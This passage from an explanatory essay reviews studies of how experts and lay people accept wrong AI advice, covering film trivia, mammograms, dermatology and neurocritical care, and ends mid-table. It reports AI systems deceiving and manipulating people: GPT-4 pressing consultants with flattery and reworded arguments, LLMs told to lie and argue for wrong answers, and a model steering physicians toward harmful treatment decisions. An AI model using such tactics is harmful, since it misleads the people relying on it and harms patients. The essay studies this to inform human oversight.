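Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only when they were more than 50% likely to be right. Under these rules in Study 3, participants with AI advice still declined only 8% of the questions, while those without it declined 41%. Those with advice got 16% right, which works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. Those without advice lost about 3 cents.

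This can't all be put down to fluency, because the researchers had instructed the LLM to answer briefly, so people were not reading long, elegant arguments. Marcoccia and colleagues mention fluency as one possible cause, but also suggest that people may have trusted the AI or found it easier to commit themselves when an answer was available. That trust was reasonable, since most people have found chatbots right about many things. The study also didn't include a reliable AI for comparison, and its film trivia questions are very different from professional review. Still, a referee who would say "I don't know" if asked whether a theorem was true might well say "yes" if she were also given a proof, and her editor needs to know whether she has checked it.

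In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge whether news headlines were true and found that the more confident judgements were more accurate. But people who were more confident in their abilities in general were less accurate.

### When the reader objects

A reviewer who doubts a human author's argument can question the author. The answer is often revealing, because an author whose argument has a real gap has to repair it or concede. Chatbots let a reviewer question an AI argument in the same way.

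Walsh's MIT Sloan School of Management article *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 employees of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. They used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

When consultants questioned a recommendation, the replies typically added statistics in its favour. If they pressed further, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept the same conclusion. Further challenges brought a wider mix of appeals to the model's credibility, the logic of the case and the user's sense of partnership. The apologies often presented the error as minor. The consultants were professionals actively trying to check the output, which makes them closer to expert reviewers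 than most participants in these experiments.

Walsh quotes one of the researchers saying that people end up persuaded or "simply beaten down", but gives no figure for how many accepted a wrong recommendation. The study is therefore better evidence of the pressure on the consultants than of its effect on them. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might respond differently when challenged.

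Other researchers have found the opposite fault, in which a chatbot drops a correct answer as soon as the user doubts it. If a system defends its wrong answers as vigorously as its right ones, a reviewer can't tell from the defence whether an answer is right. She can't learn this from a concession either if the system gives way to every objection. Objecting helps her only if the reply contains something she can check, such as the missing step, and she then checks it.

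### AI against expert human persuaders

Most of the models in these experiments were not chosen or instructed to be as persuasive as possible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive current systems can be when told to persuade. In the study, 6,923 online survey participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The experts in this study were the persuaders.

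The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, four of them world champions, had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
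| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | – | about 14 points |

None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

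The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the unrestricted one made about 37. Over a typical 14-minute conversation, 37 claims is one every 23 seconds, too fast for anyone to verify them while also replying.

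Persuasiveness followed the number of claims more closely than the number of accurate ones. Whether people felt that their partner had made things up was nearly unrelated to the share of claims that were false. This fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations raise confidence without helping people to judge them, though opinions on policy have no right answer to measure accuracy against. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), but still substantial.

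The AI changed behaviour as well as opinions. In the last experiment, people talked with either the AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A reviewer may have to approve an argument on the afternoon she reads it, without the months a voter has to return to an earlier view.

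## When an expert's confidence protects and when it exposes

Most readers in those experiments had no firm opinion before they saw the AI's answer. An expert reviewer often has one, and decades of research suggest that people with firm opinions give too little weight to advice. An overconfident expert might dismiss whatever an AI system argues. Her overconfidence would then protect her from its wrong arguments, especially on the questions where she overrates herself most.

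This is a serious objection to the idea that experts accept wrong arguments most often at the edge of their competence. But it concerns an expert's confidence in her answer. Confidence in her checking could have the opposite effect, because if she is sure she would notice a mistake, she has little reason to look hard for one.

### Why people discount advice

To measure how much people listen to advice, psychologists usually ask for an estimate, show the person someone else's estimate, and ask again. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that the person closes:

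weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 Israeli students for the dates of fifteen historical events. He then showed them an estimate for each event, drawn at random from fifty that other students had made, and paid a bonus for accurate final answers. A weight of 0 means ignoring this advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. The other students probably knew about as much as the participants, so the sensible weight was around 0.5. The average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 participants averaged below 0.5.

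In the paper's sample question, a student first guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the adviser says 1830. A student who gave this advice a weight of 0.27 would answer 1885. One who averaged the two dates would answer 1867 or 1868, much closer to the correct date of 1869. Averaging isn't always this accurate. Advice did make Yaniv's students more accurate, but by less than it could have.

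Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. People who know more about a subject have more reasons of their own, so they should give advice less weight, and in his studies they did. People also gave less weight to advice that was further from their first estimate. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had earlier found that people discount advice, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. According to *Social information use and social information waste*, a review of five kinds of experiment found 45 studies in which people used information from others too little and four in which they used it too much.

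Experts seem to discount advice from algorithms too. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that members of the public relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than the public did, which hurt their accuracy. These professionals worked in national security, according to NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a talk by Logg. Similarly, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance on reasoning questions tended to rely too little on an AI system.

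If experts treat AI arguments as they treat this kind of advice, they will reject many good arguments and accept few bad ones. The specialists and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament, who barely changed each other's minds, behaved much like this. However, the advice in Yaniv's experiments was just a number. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, they should discount it less when an AI system supplies twelve pages of reasons. A reviewer may then see more of the system's reasons than she can remember of her own.

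### Arguing students out of answers they were sure of

Jones and colleagues compared advice with and without reasons, using the 30 questions, each with two options, that they had designed so that students would do badly. One question describes a canoe carrying a rock in a swimming pool, and asks whether the water level rises or falls when someone drops the rock into the pool. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. In a trial run, 19% of students got this right.

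Participants answered all thirty questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was always GPT-4.5, an LLM, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time with some participants and never with others. Some experiments had a third group, for whom it was right half the time. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant.

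In the first two experiments, which had 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one on which the student felt very unsure. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, the LLM persuaded 95% of them on the fifth question if it had been right on the first four and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. When they did not learn the right answers, the figures were 90% and 89%. Across the first experiment, students' confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

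The third experiment, with 420 students, is a harder test of whether confidence protects people. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Some students had a conversation with the LLM, which argued for the wrong answer, while others saw only a one-line hint that named the wrong answer as correct. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

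| Adviser's record | Students learned the right answers | After a conversation | After a bare hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Wrong four times | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Right four times | No | 38% | 19% |
| Wrong four times | No | 48% | 16% |
| All students | | 42% | 17% |

The hint had some effect, but less than half as much as the conversation. Students discounted the bare hint much as Yaniv's students discounted a bare date. When the adviser could give reasons and answer objections, 42% of students abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Some of them may have had second thoughts on their own, since no group answered the question a second time without advice. But second thoughts can't explain much of the 42%, because only 6% changed their answer after a hint from an adviser they knew had been wrong four times.

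The 67% figure may matter most for people who use AI at work. Those students had seen the adviser proved right four times before they met its first wrong argument. A reviewer who has used a good AI system for a year will usually meet its mistakes the same way, after a run of correct answers.

The experiment exaggerates the danger in some respects. An LLM instructed to win an argument differs from one that has made a mistake, and the students had no money at stake. The conversations were also short (averaging 1.2 minutes in the first experiment), whereas a reviewer can take longer and look things up.

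### What an adviser's record taught them

Four straight errors by the LLM lowered students' trust in it only when the experimenters told them the right answers. Students could often recognise a bad argument without this help. In the third experiment, among students who had conversations with the LLM but didn't learn the answers, it won 81% of its disagreements over the first four questions when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Although these students had rejected some of its bad arguments, they were no warier of it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the LLM was unreliable.

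This differs from the earlier research on advice, in which people learned which advisers to trust without being told the answers. The form of the advice may explain the difference. An adviser who dates the signing of the American constitution to 1450 shows his ignorance to anyone who knows roughly when it happened. A two-option answer reveals much less, and an LLM can explain why an odd-looking answer is correct. A reviewer's verdict on a proof is more like a two-option answer than a date, and she may not learn for years whether she was right.

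Trust in the LLM also started high. In the fourth experiment, which recruited adults online and used GPT-5, the LLM won 83% of its disagreements on the first question, before it had any record, while human advisers won 50%. On the last question, human advisers won 65% of disagreements when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one, while GPT-5 won 78% and 63%. The gap looks smaller for GPT-5, as one would expect if it can make a good case for anything, but the experiment was too small to show that the two gaps really differ.

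### Confidence helps people who are right

Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the LLM disagreed with the participant and its record could not have shown whether it was right. They used these conversations to estimate how often the LLM would persuade the participant at different levels of initial confidence.

| Participant's first answer | LLM argues for | Wins if participant was 50% confident | Wins if participant was 90% confident |
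|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83% | 77% |

The objection from advice research is therefore partly correct. Confidence made people harder to persuade, and it helped most when the LLM was wrong. But people who were confident and mistaken still accepted most corrections, so confidence did not simply make people stubborn. Confident participants probably remembered more about the question, which would have helped them see the fault in a false argument.

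But this protection depends on the reviewer's own answer being right, and near the limits of her competence it often isn't. In these experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The questions were unusually misleading, so confident experts should be wrong much less often in their own field, though their error rate rises on harder cases.

Suppose that a reviewer decides whether each theorem is true before she reads the AI's proof, and that the proof reaches the wrong conclusion. She accepts it whenever the conclusion matches her own view, and the AI talks her round in one in five of the other cases. On routine theorems her view is right 90% of the time, so she accepts 10% of the wrong proofs because she shares the mistake and another 18% because the AI persuades her, which makes 28%. On hard theorems her view is right half the time, and the total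 is 50% plus 10%, or 60%. She needn't have become any easier to persuade. (If a question has many possible answers, her mistakes will coincide with the AI's less often.)

A proof can also be flawed when its conclusion is true, as some of the First Proof submissions may have been. A reviewer who is correctly confident that the theorem holds has less reason to suspect the proof, so she is more likely to miss a gap in it.

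Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were more confident and more accurate on those questions, but no better at resisting the LLM. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking resisted it slightly better. These results are weak evidence about experts, since only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced". A specialist who has worked on a problem for years may resist in ways that a student with a few physics courses can't.

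Confident readers may also be more willing to object, and objecting sometimes worked. The researchers had told the LLM never to concede, but it conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer, compared with one of the 1,467 in which it argued for a right one. It conceded more often when the participant had initially disagreed with it (11%) than when the participant had agreed (2.6%). In these conversations, a concession was very good evidence of an error. Nearly half of the concessions concerned a single question about how fast a sourdough starter grows, on which the false answer was hard to defend consistently. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so a reviewer can't count on newer models to concede when they are wrong.

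### Pathologists and an AI estimate

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that medical professionals' confidence before and after seeing an AI's answer had opposite associations with reliance on it. The 28 participants all worked with tissue samples. Twenty-five were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, which laboratories need to know before some genetic tests. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate and markings that showed which cells it had detected. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

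On average the AI helped, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a limit of ten seconds per image. Rosbach and colleagues also checked which side of 25% each estimate fell on, because one genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, a participant switched from the right side to the wrong side in agreement with the AI, while in 29 a participant switched from the wrong side to the right side in agreement with it.

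The 7% understates how readily participants gave way when the AI was wrong, because it is a share of all 560 estimates. This error was possible only when the AI was wrong and the participant had started out right.

The researchers then scored reliance on each image from 0 (the person kept their first estimate) to 1 (the person adopted the AI's). The average was 0.51. The next table shows how reliance varied with experience and confidence. The last column multiplies the effect of one step by the number of steps on the scale.

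| Measure | Change in reliance per step | From lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, in four bands from under 5 to over 15 years | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Confidence in the unaided estimate, from 1 to 5 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Confidence in the assisted estimate, from 1 to 5 | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The more confident participants were in their unaided estimates, the less they relied on the AI, as research on advice would predict, but this effect was small and only just reached statistical significance. The more confident they were in their assisted estimates, the more they relied on it. Confidence in the assisted estimate is the closest this study comes to measuring participants' confidence in their own checking, but it does not measure that directly. Participants rated these estimates after seeing the AI's number, so they may have felt sure because they agreed with it, in which case their reliance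 caused their confidence.

The effect of experience may also have a simpler explanation. Anyone who estimates a percentage twice, two weeks apart, will give somewhat different answers, and the reliance score counts such a change as movement towards the AI even if the participant ignored it. Experienced pathologists probably repeat their own estimates more consistently, which would make them look less reliant on the AI. The study had no group that judged the images twice without the AI, so it can't show how much of the movement was ordinary variation. It also tested only a number and some markings on an image, which gives little evidence of how a written argument would have affected the same people.

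### A model with invented numbers

A simple model can show how confidence in one's checking might cause a peak in wrong acceptance at the edge of competence. Suppose that a reviewer receives a wrong AI argument. She either declines to judge it or checks it, and the check is either quick or full. Then

wrong acceptance = (1 − r) × [q × a + (1 − q) × b]

where r is the chance that she declines, q is the chance that she makes only a quick check if she doesn't decline, a is the chance that a quick check misses the error, and b is the chance that a full check misses it. Her competence determines a and b. Her confidence in her checking affects r and q, because a reviewer who is sure that she would notice an error seldom declines and often thinks a quick check is enough.

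All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Where the argument falls | r | q | a | b | Wrong arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core of her field | 0 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 11% |
| Edge of her competence | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Outside her field | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Edge, if she is well calibrated | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 18% |

At the edge, for example, quick checks contribute 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and full checks contribute 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, for a total of 0.48. She judges nine arguments in ten, so she accepts 0.9 × 0.48, or about 43% of them.

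An expert's checks are worst outside her field, where even a full check misses half the errors. She knows this and declines most arguments there, so she accepts few wrong ones. At the edge of her field she behaves almost as she does in its core, although her quick checks miss four times as many errors.

The well-calibrated reviewer in the last row is no better at finding errors than the one in the second row, but she knows how likely she is to miss them. If she declined half the arguments and checked the rest as the other reviewer does, she would accept 24% of the wrong ones. She also does more full checks, which lower this to 18%. On these numbers, better calibration would more than halve wrong acceptance without any added knowledge of the subject.

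The peak depends heavily on how often she declines to judge arguments outside her field. If she declined only 10% of them, as she does at the edge, she would accept 50% of the wrong ones, and the worst place would be outside her field. With the other numbers unchanged, the edge stays worst only if she declines more than about 23% of the arguments from outside. It is not known whether experts decline that often when they have an AI argument in front of them. In the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could consult an LLM almost stopped saying "I don't know". Professional reviewers may not change that much, but if they did, the 70% in the table would be far too high.

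She could also accept a larger share of wrong arguments in routine work than at the edge of her field, but only if her quick checks there were much worse than the table assumes. By the table's figures, even if she never did a full check in the core of her field, she would accept only 15% of the wrong arguments. To exceed the rate at the edge, she would have to miss more than 43% of the errors in routine work, which might happen if she had stopped reading routine arguments altogether.

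The formula leaves out the sound arguments that a reviewer declines along with the wrong ones. Suppose that 60 of every 100 arguments at the edge are sound, and that each reviewer declines sound and wrong arguments equally often and accepts every sound argument she judges. The first reviewer accepts 54 sound arguments and 17 wrong ones, and the well-calibrated reviewer accepts 30 sound and 7 wrong. The well-calibrated reviewer therefore accepts 10 fewer wrong arguments but also 24 fewer sound ones, and the share of accepted arguments that are wrong falls only from 24% to 19%.

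She would do much better if she could tell which arguments she was likely to misjudge. If she still declined half of the wrong arguments but only a tenth of the sound ones, she would accept 54 sound arguments and 7 wrong ones, so 12% of those she accepted would be wrong. If she can't tell, her editor has to pay a second specialist to read all the arguments she declines to recover the sound ones among them.

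## Experiments in which experts were given wrong AI advice

In that model, the reviewer accepts 43% of wrong arguments at the edge of her competence, but this figure comes from invented numbers. Researchers have given real doctors AI advice and recorded what they did when it was wrong. Most of this advice was much shorter than a written proof or a consultant's report, though the doctors were working in or near their own field, unlike the students and online volunteers in most of the earlier experiments.

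To interpret each experiment, we need to know how accurate the doctors were without the AI, because wrong advice can't lead a doctor away from the right answer if she would have been wrong anyway. We also need to know how often the AI was wrong. An AI that is rarely wrong is usually worth following, so accepting its mistakes is less unreasonable.

### Radiologists and a wrong suggestion

The best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), tested for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite available contrary evidence. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to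 trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the others but still misrated more than half of the images. They had over 15 years' experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

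All the radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the table above doesn't show how often they would have misrated the same 12 images alone. In a smaller study, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for cerebral aneurysms, weak spots in arteries that can burst, with and without an AI system's marks (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*). On some scans, the system had marked something harmless. The table below shows how often each group rated those scans as unremarkable.

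| Experience | Without the AI | With the AI's false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without the AI, the groups were about equally good at recognising that these scans showed nothing suspicious. But the false mark changed many of the inexperienced readers' ratings and had no overall effect on those of the very experienced, so unaided accuracy can't explain the difference. Perhaps the experienced readers could identify the harmless feature, while the others only had an impression that the scan looked normal. There were only nine readers, so one or two unusually independent people could also have produced much of the difference.

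An AI system can also mislead experts by missing a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, describes an eye-tracking study in which the system missed cancers. When it did, the typical radiologist's sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Radiologists also spent less time looking at the images the system had wrongly cleared, which suggests that an all-clear from the AI can lead them to check less thoroughly.

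These experiments exaggerate how often a radiologist would meet wrong advice, since a system that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms would be a poor product. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats evidence from simulated readings as a reason for further research, not as proof of harm in practice. The review also describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support. Radiologists in that trial may also have accepted some of the system's mistakes, but its help outweighed them.

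### Explanations for lay people, students and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested what happens when an LLM gives reasons in words, which a rating or a heat map does not. The work appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department.

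In the first experiment, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided which showed harmless moles and which showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image-recognition system gave a verdict on each photograph, which was right for 10 and wrong for 2. Some people saw only the verdict and how confident the system was. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the verdict, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an LLM that can interpret pictures. The LLM had to explain whatever verdict the image system had reached, so its explanations for two photographs supported a wrong verdict.

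People's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% overall. The next table shows the change in percentage points, separately for right and wrong verdicts.

| What accompanied the verdict | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. This suggests that it made people follow the AI more without making them better at choosing when to follow it. If the effects stayed the same at other error rates, people would gain from verdicts with explanations as long as the AI was right more than about 61% of the time, and from verdicts alone above about 63%.

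The second experiment gave 153 primary care doctors, with an average of six years in practice, the much harder task of naming the disease in a photograph from scratch. They could list up to three possibilities. Without the AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. With the AI, which was right about four times in five, their first answer was right 21.5 percentage points more often. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted its errors, and Columbia DBMI calls expertise a firewall.

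However, a doctor who is right 11.5% of the time has little accuracy to lose. Suppose she sees 100 photographs that the AI misdiagnoses, and that alone she would have got 12 right. If she keeps her 12 right answers and replaces 60 of her mistakes with the AI's, her accuracy stays at 12%, although she has accepted 60 wrong diagnoses. The reported result is consistent with this, and also with her ignoring the AI. To tell the two apart, we need to know how often the doctors' final answer matched the AI's wrong one.

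There is some indirect evidence that the doctors discounted the AI's advice, as described in the last section. If the whole 21.5-point gain in first-answer accuracy came from cases where the AI was right, the doctors put the correct diagnosis first in about 39% of those cases, even though it was on the screen. Accuracy over all three answers rose by 43.5 points, so many doctors seem to have added the AI's diagnosis lower down their list.

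Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. They called people deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors, with a likely range from under 1 point to 13. But people can also fit this definition because they lack knowledge. A doctor who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each photograph right would still have a 78% chance of missing both of two photographs on which the AI was wrong. If the students knew less dermatology, more of them would fit the definition even if they paid the AI no more attention. Lay people were right about 70% of the time unaided, which makes that chance only 9%, so for them fitting the definition is stronger evidence of deference.

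The order also mattered. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the rest saw the AI's first. Among doctors who read LLM explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, as saying that a doctor normally has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. Seeing the AI's answer first would deprive her of that check.

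The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Xu and colleagues divided 153 doctors among eight conditions, which leaves about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 percentage points is three or four people. Final accuracy didn't depend on the order either, though the researchers report worse results when the AI was wrong and its advice came first. In this task, the diagnosis a doctor already had in mind was wrong nearly nine times in ten, so checking the AI's advice against it would catch some of the AI's errors, but mostly by replacing them with the doctor's own.

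LLM explanations did make doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without any AI, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, explanations of wrong verdicts had the opposite effect. The doctors who read LLM explanations gained the least accuracy from the AI, although the shortfall could be due to chance. If these results hold up, an explanation can help an expert to see how much she knows about a case without making her more likely to solve it. Only a quarter of the 153 doctors saw LLM explanations, so they rest on a few dozen people.

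### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, come closest to measuring whether experts can check an AI system's reasons. They built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and answers questions with citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. Twenty had at least ten years' experience after specialist training.

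For each question, the physicians first gave their own answer. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and judged whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer. Finally, they could keep their own answer or change it. Their invitations had not mentioned that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own errors and abandoned 23 correct answers. The average hides a large difference in how they treated advice they thought was well supported:

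| Situation | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row shows a failure of checking rather than of knowledge. In all 48 cases the physician had already chosen the correct answer, but in 23 she then judged that a passage supported a different one, which no passage could really have established. She had to rate every passage before going on, so she had not skipped the check. Chanda and colleagues think that many passages were about the right disease or drug but lacked the fact needed to settle the question. The referees in the second First Proof round found the same fault in some of the AI proofs.

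These are small numbers. The researchers' 95% interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%, and for the 92% from 79% to 100%. These intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A more serious problem is that the physicians themselves decided which passages were supportive, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already wavering might have read the passages generously, while one who was sure of her own answer might have dismissed them. In that case the ratings would partly reflect how persuaded the physicians were, and the passages would have had less influence than the table suggests.

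Even so, switching to CORA's answer was usually sensible. The table covers 219 disagreements in which either CORA or the physician was right, and CORA was right in 171 (78%). It was right in 121 of the 144 cases (84%) where the physician judged a passage supportive, and in 50 of the 75 (67%) where she judged none supportive. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 141 of the 219 cases. If they had always adopted CORA's answer, they would have been right in 171, but they would also have accepted all of its mistakes.

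So physicians could not have avoided the harm simply by trusting CORA less. Their judgement of the passages did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough, because they found support for 71% of the right answers to questions they had initially got wrong and for 48% of the wrong answers to questions they had initially got right. Their checking had some resolution, in the sense used earlier, but not much.

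The 48 cases also leave out some of the most important ones, those nearest the limit of the physician's competence. From the counts that Chanda and colleagues report, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and in 44 of those the physician's first answer was wrong too. The resistance figures exclude these 44 because the physician had no right answer to defend. None of them ended with a correct answer. In another 17, CORA's error led the physician to abandon a right answer, so physicians finished with a wrong answer in 61 of the 92 cases, or 66%. Some of the 61 may have been different mistakes from CORA's. If all 17 switched to CORA's answer, the rate of wrong acceptance is between 18% and 66%, depending on how many of the 44 finished in agreement with CORA.

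### An AI told to mislead

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tested physicians who could talk to the AI while it was trying to mislead them. CORA's mistakes, by contrast, were unintentional, and the physicians could not argue with it. The 225 participants in the 2026 study came from 42 countries and eight medical disciplines, and all worked in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for patients with severe brain and nervous system conditions. They made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment in anonymised cases.

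Each physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing that they differed. The researchers had told the model to steer the physician towards the correct options in one condition and towards harmful options in the other. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | AI told to help | AI told to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were harmful | 2% | 49% |
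| Decisions that were correct | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The remaining decisions, 15% with the helpful AI and 26% with the misleading one, were neither correct nor harmful. Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation. The other 49 did report something unusual, but they may have become suspicious only afterwards, or noticed a particular error without doubting the rest.

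The comparison is between misleading and helpful AI, with no baseline of physicians working alone, so part of the gap may come from the helpful AI improving their accuracy. If these physicians would have got 60% right without help, for example, the misleading AI lowered their accuracy by 35 points and the helpful AI raised it by 23. The harmful decisions are stronger evidence of the misleading AI's effect, because experienced specialists would presumably not choose a harmful option half the time on their own.

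An AI system that makes an ordinary mistake may be easier to catch than one that chooses its errors and defends them to persuade, so we can infer little from this result about how often physicians accept wrong advice in daily use. But the specialists in neurocritical care were clearly not immune, even in their own field. This weakens the hope that specialists would do much better than the undergraduates in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, whom an LLM talked out of correct answers.

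### Doctors who saw the outcomes

Experts who can't spot a wrong suggestion by examining it might still learn from its results. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with a made-up disease and drug. Physicians recruited online saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI system had labelled each patient as either highly or less sensitive to the drug, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

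In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the correct rating for both groups was 50. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment | Label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
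| Drug works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
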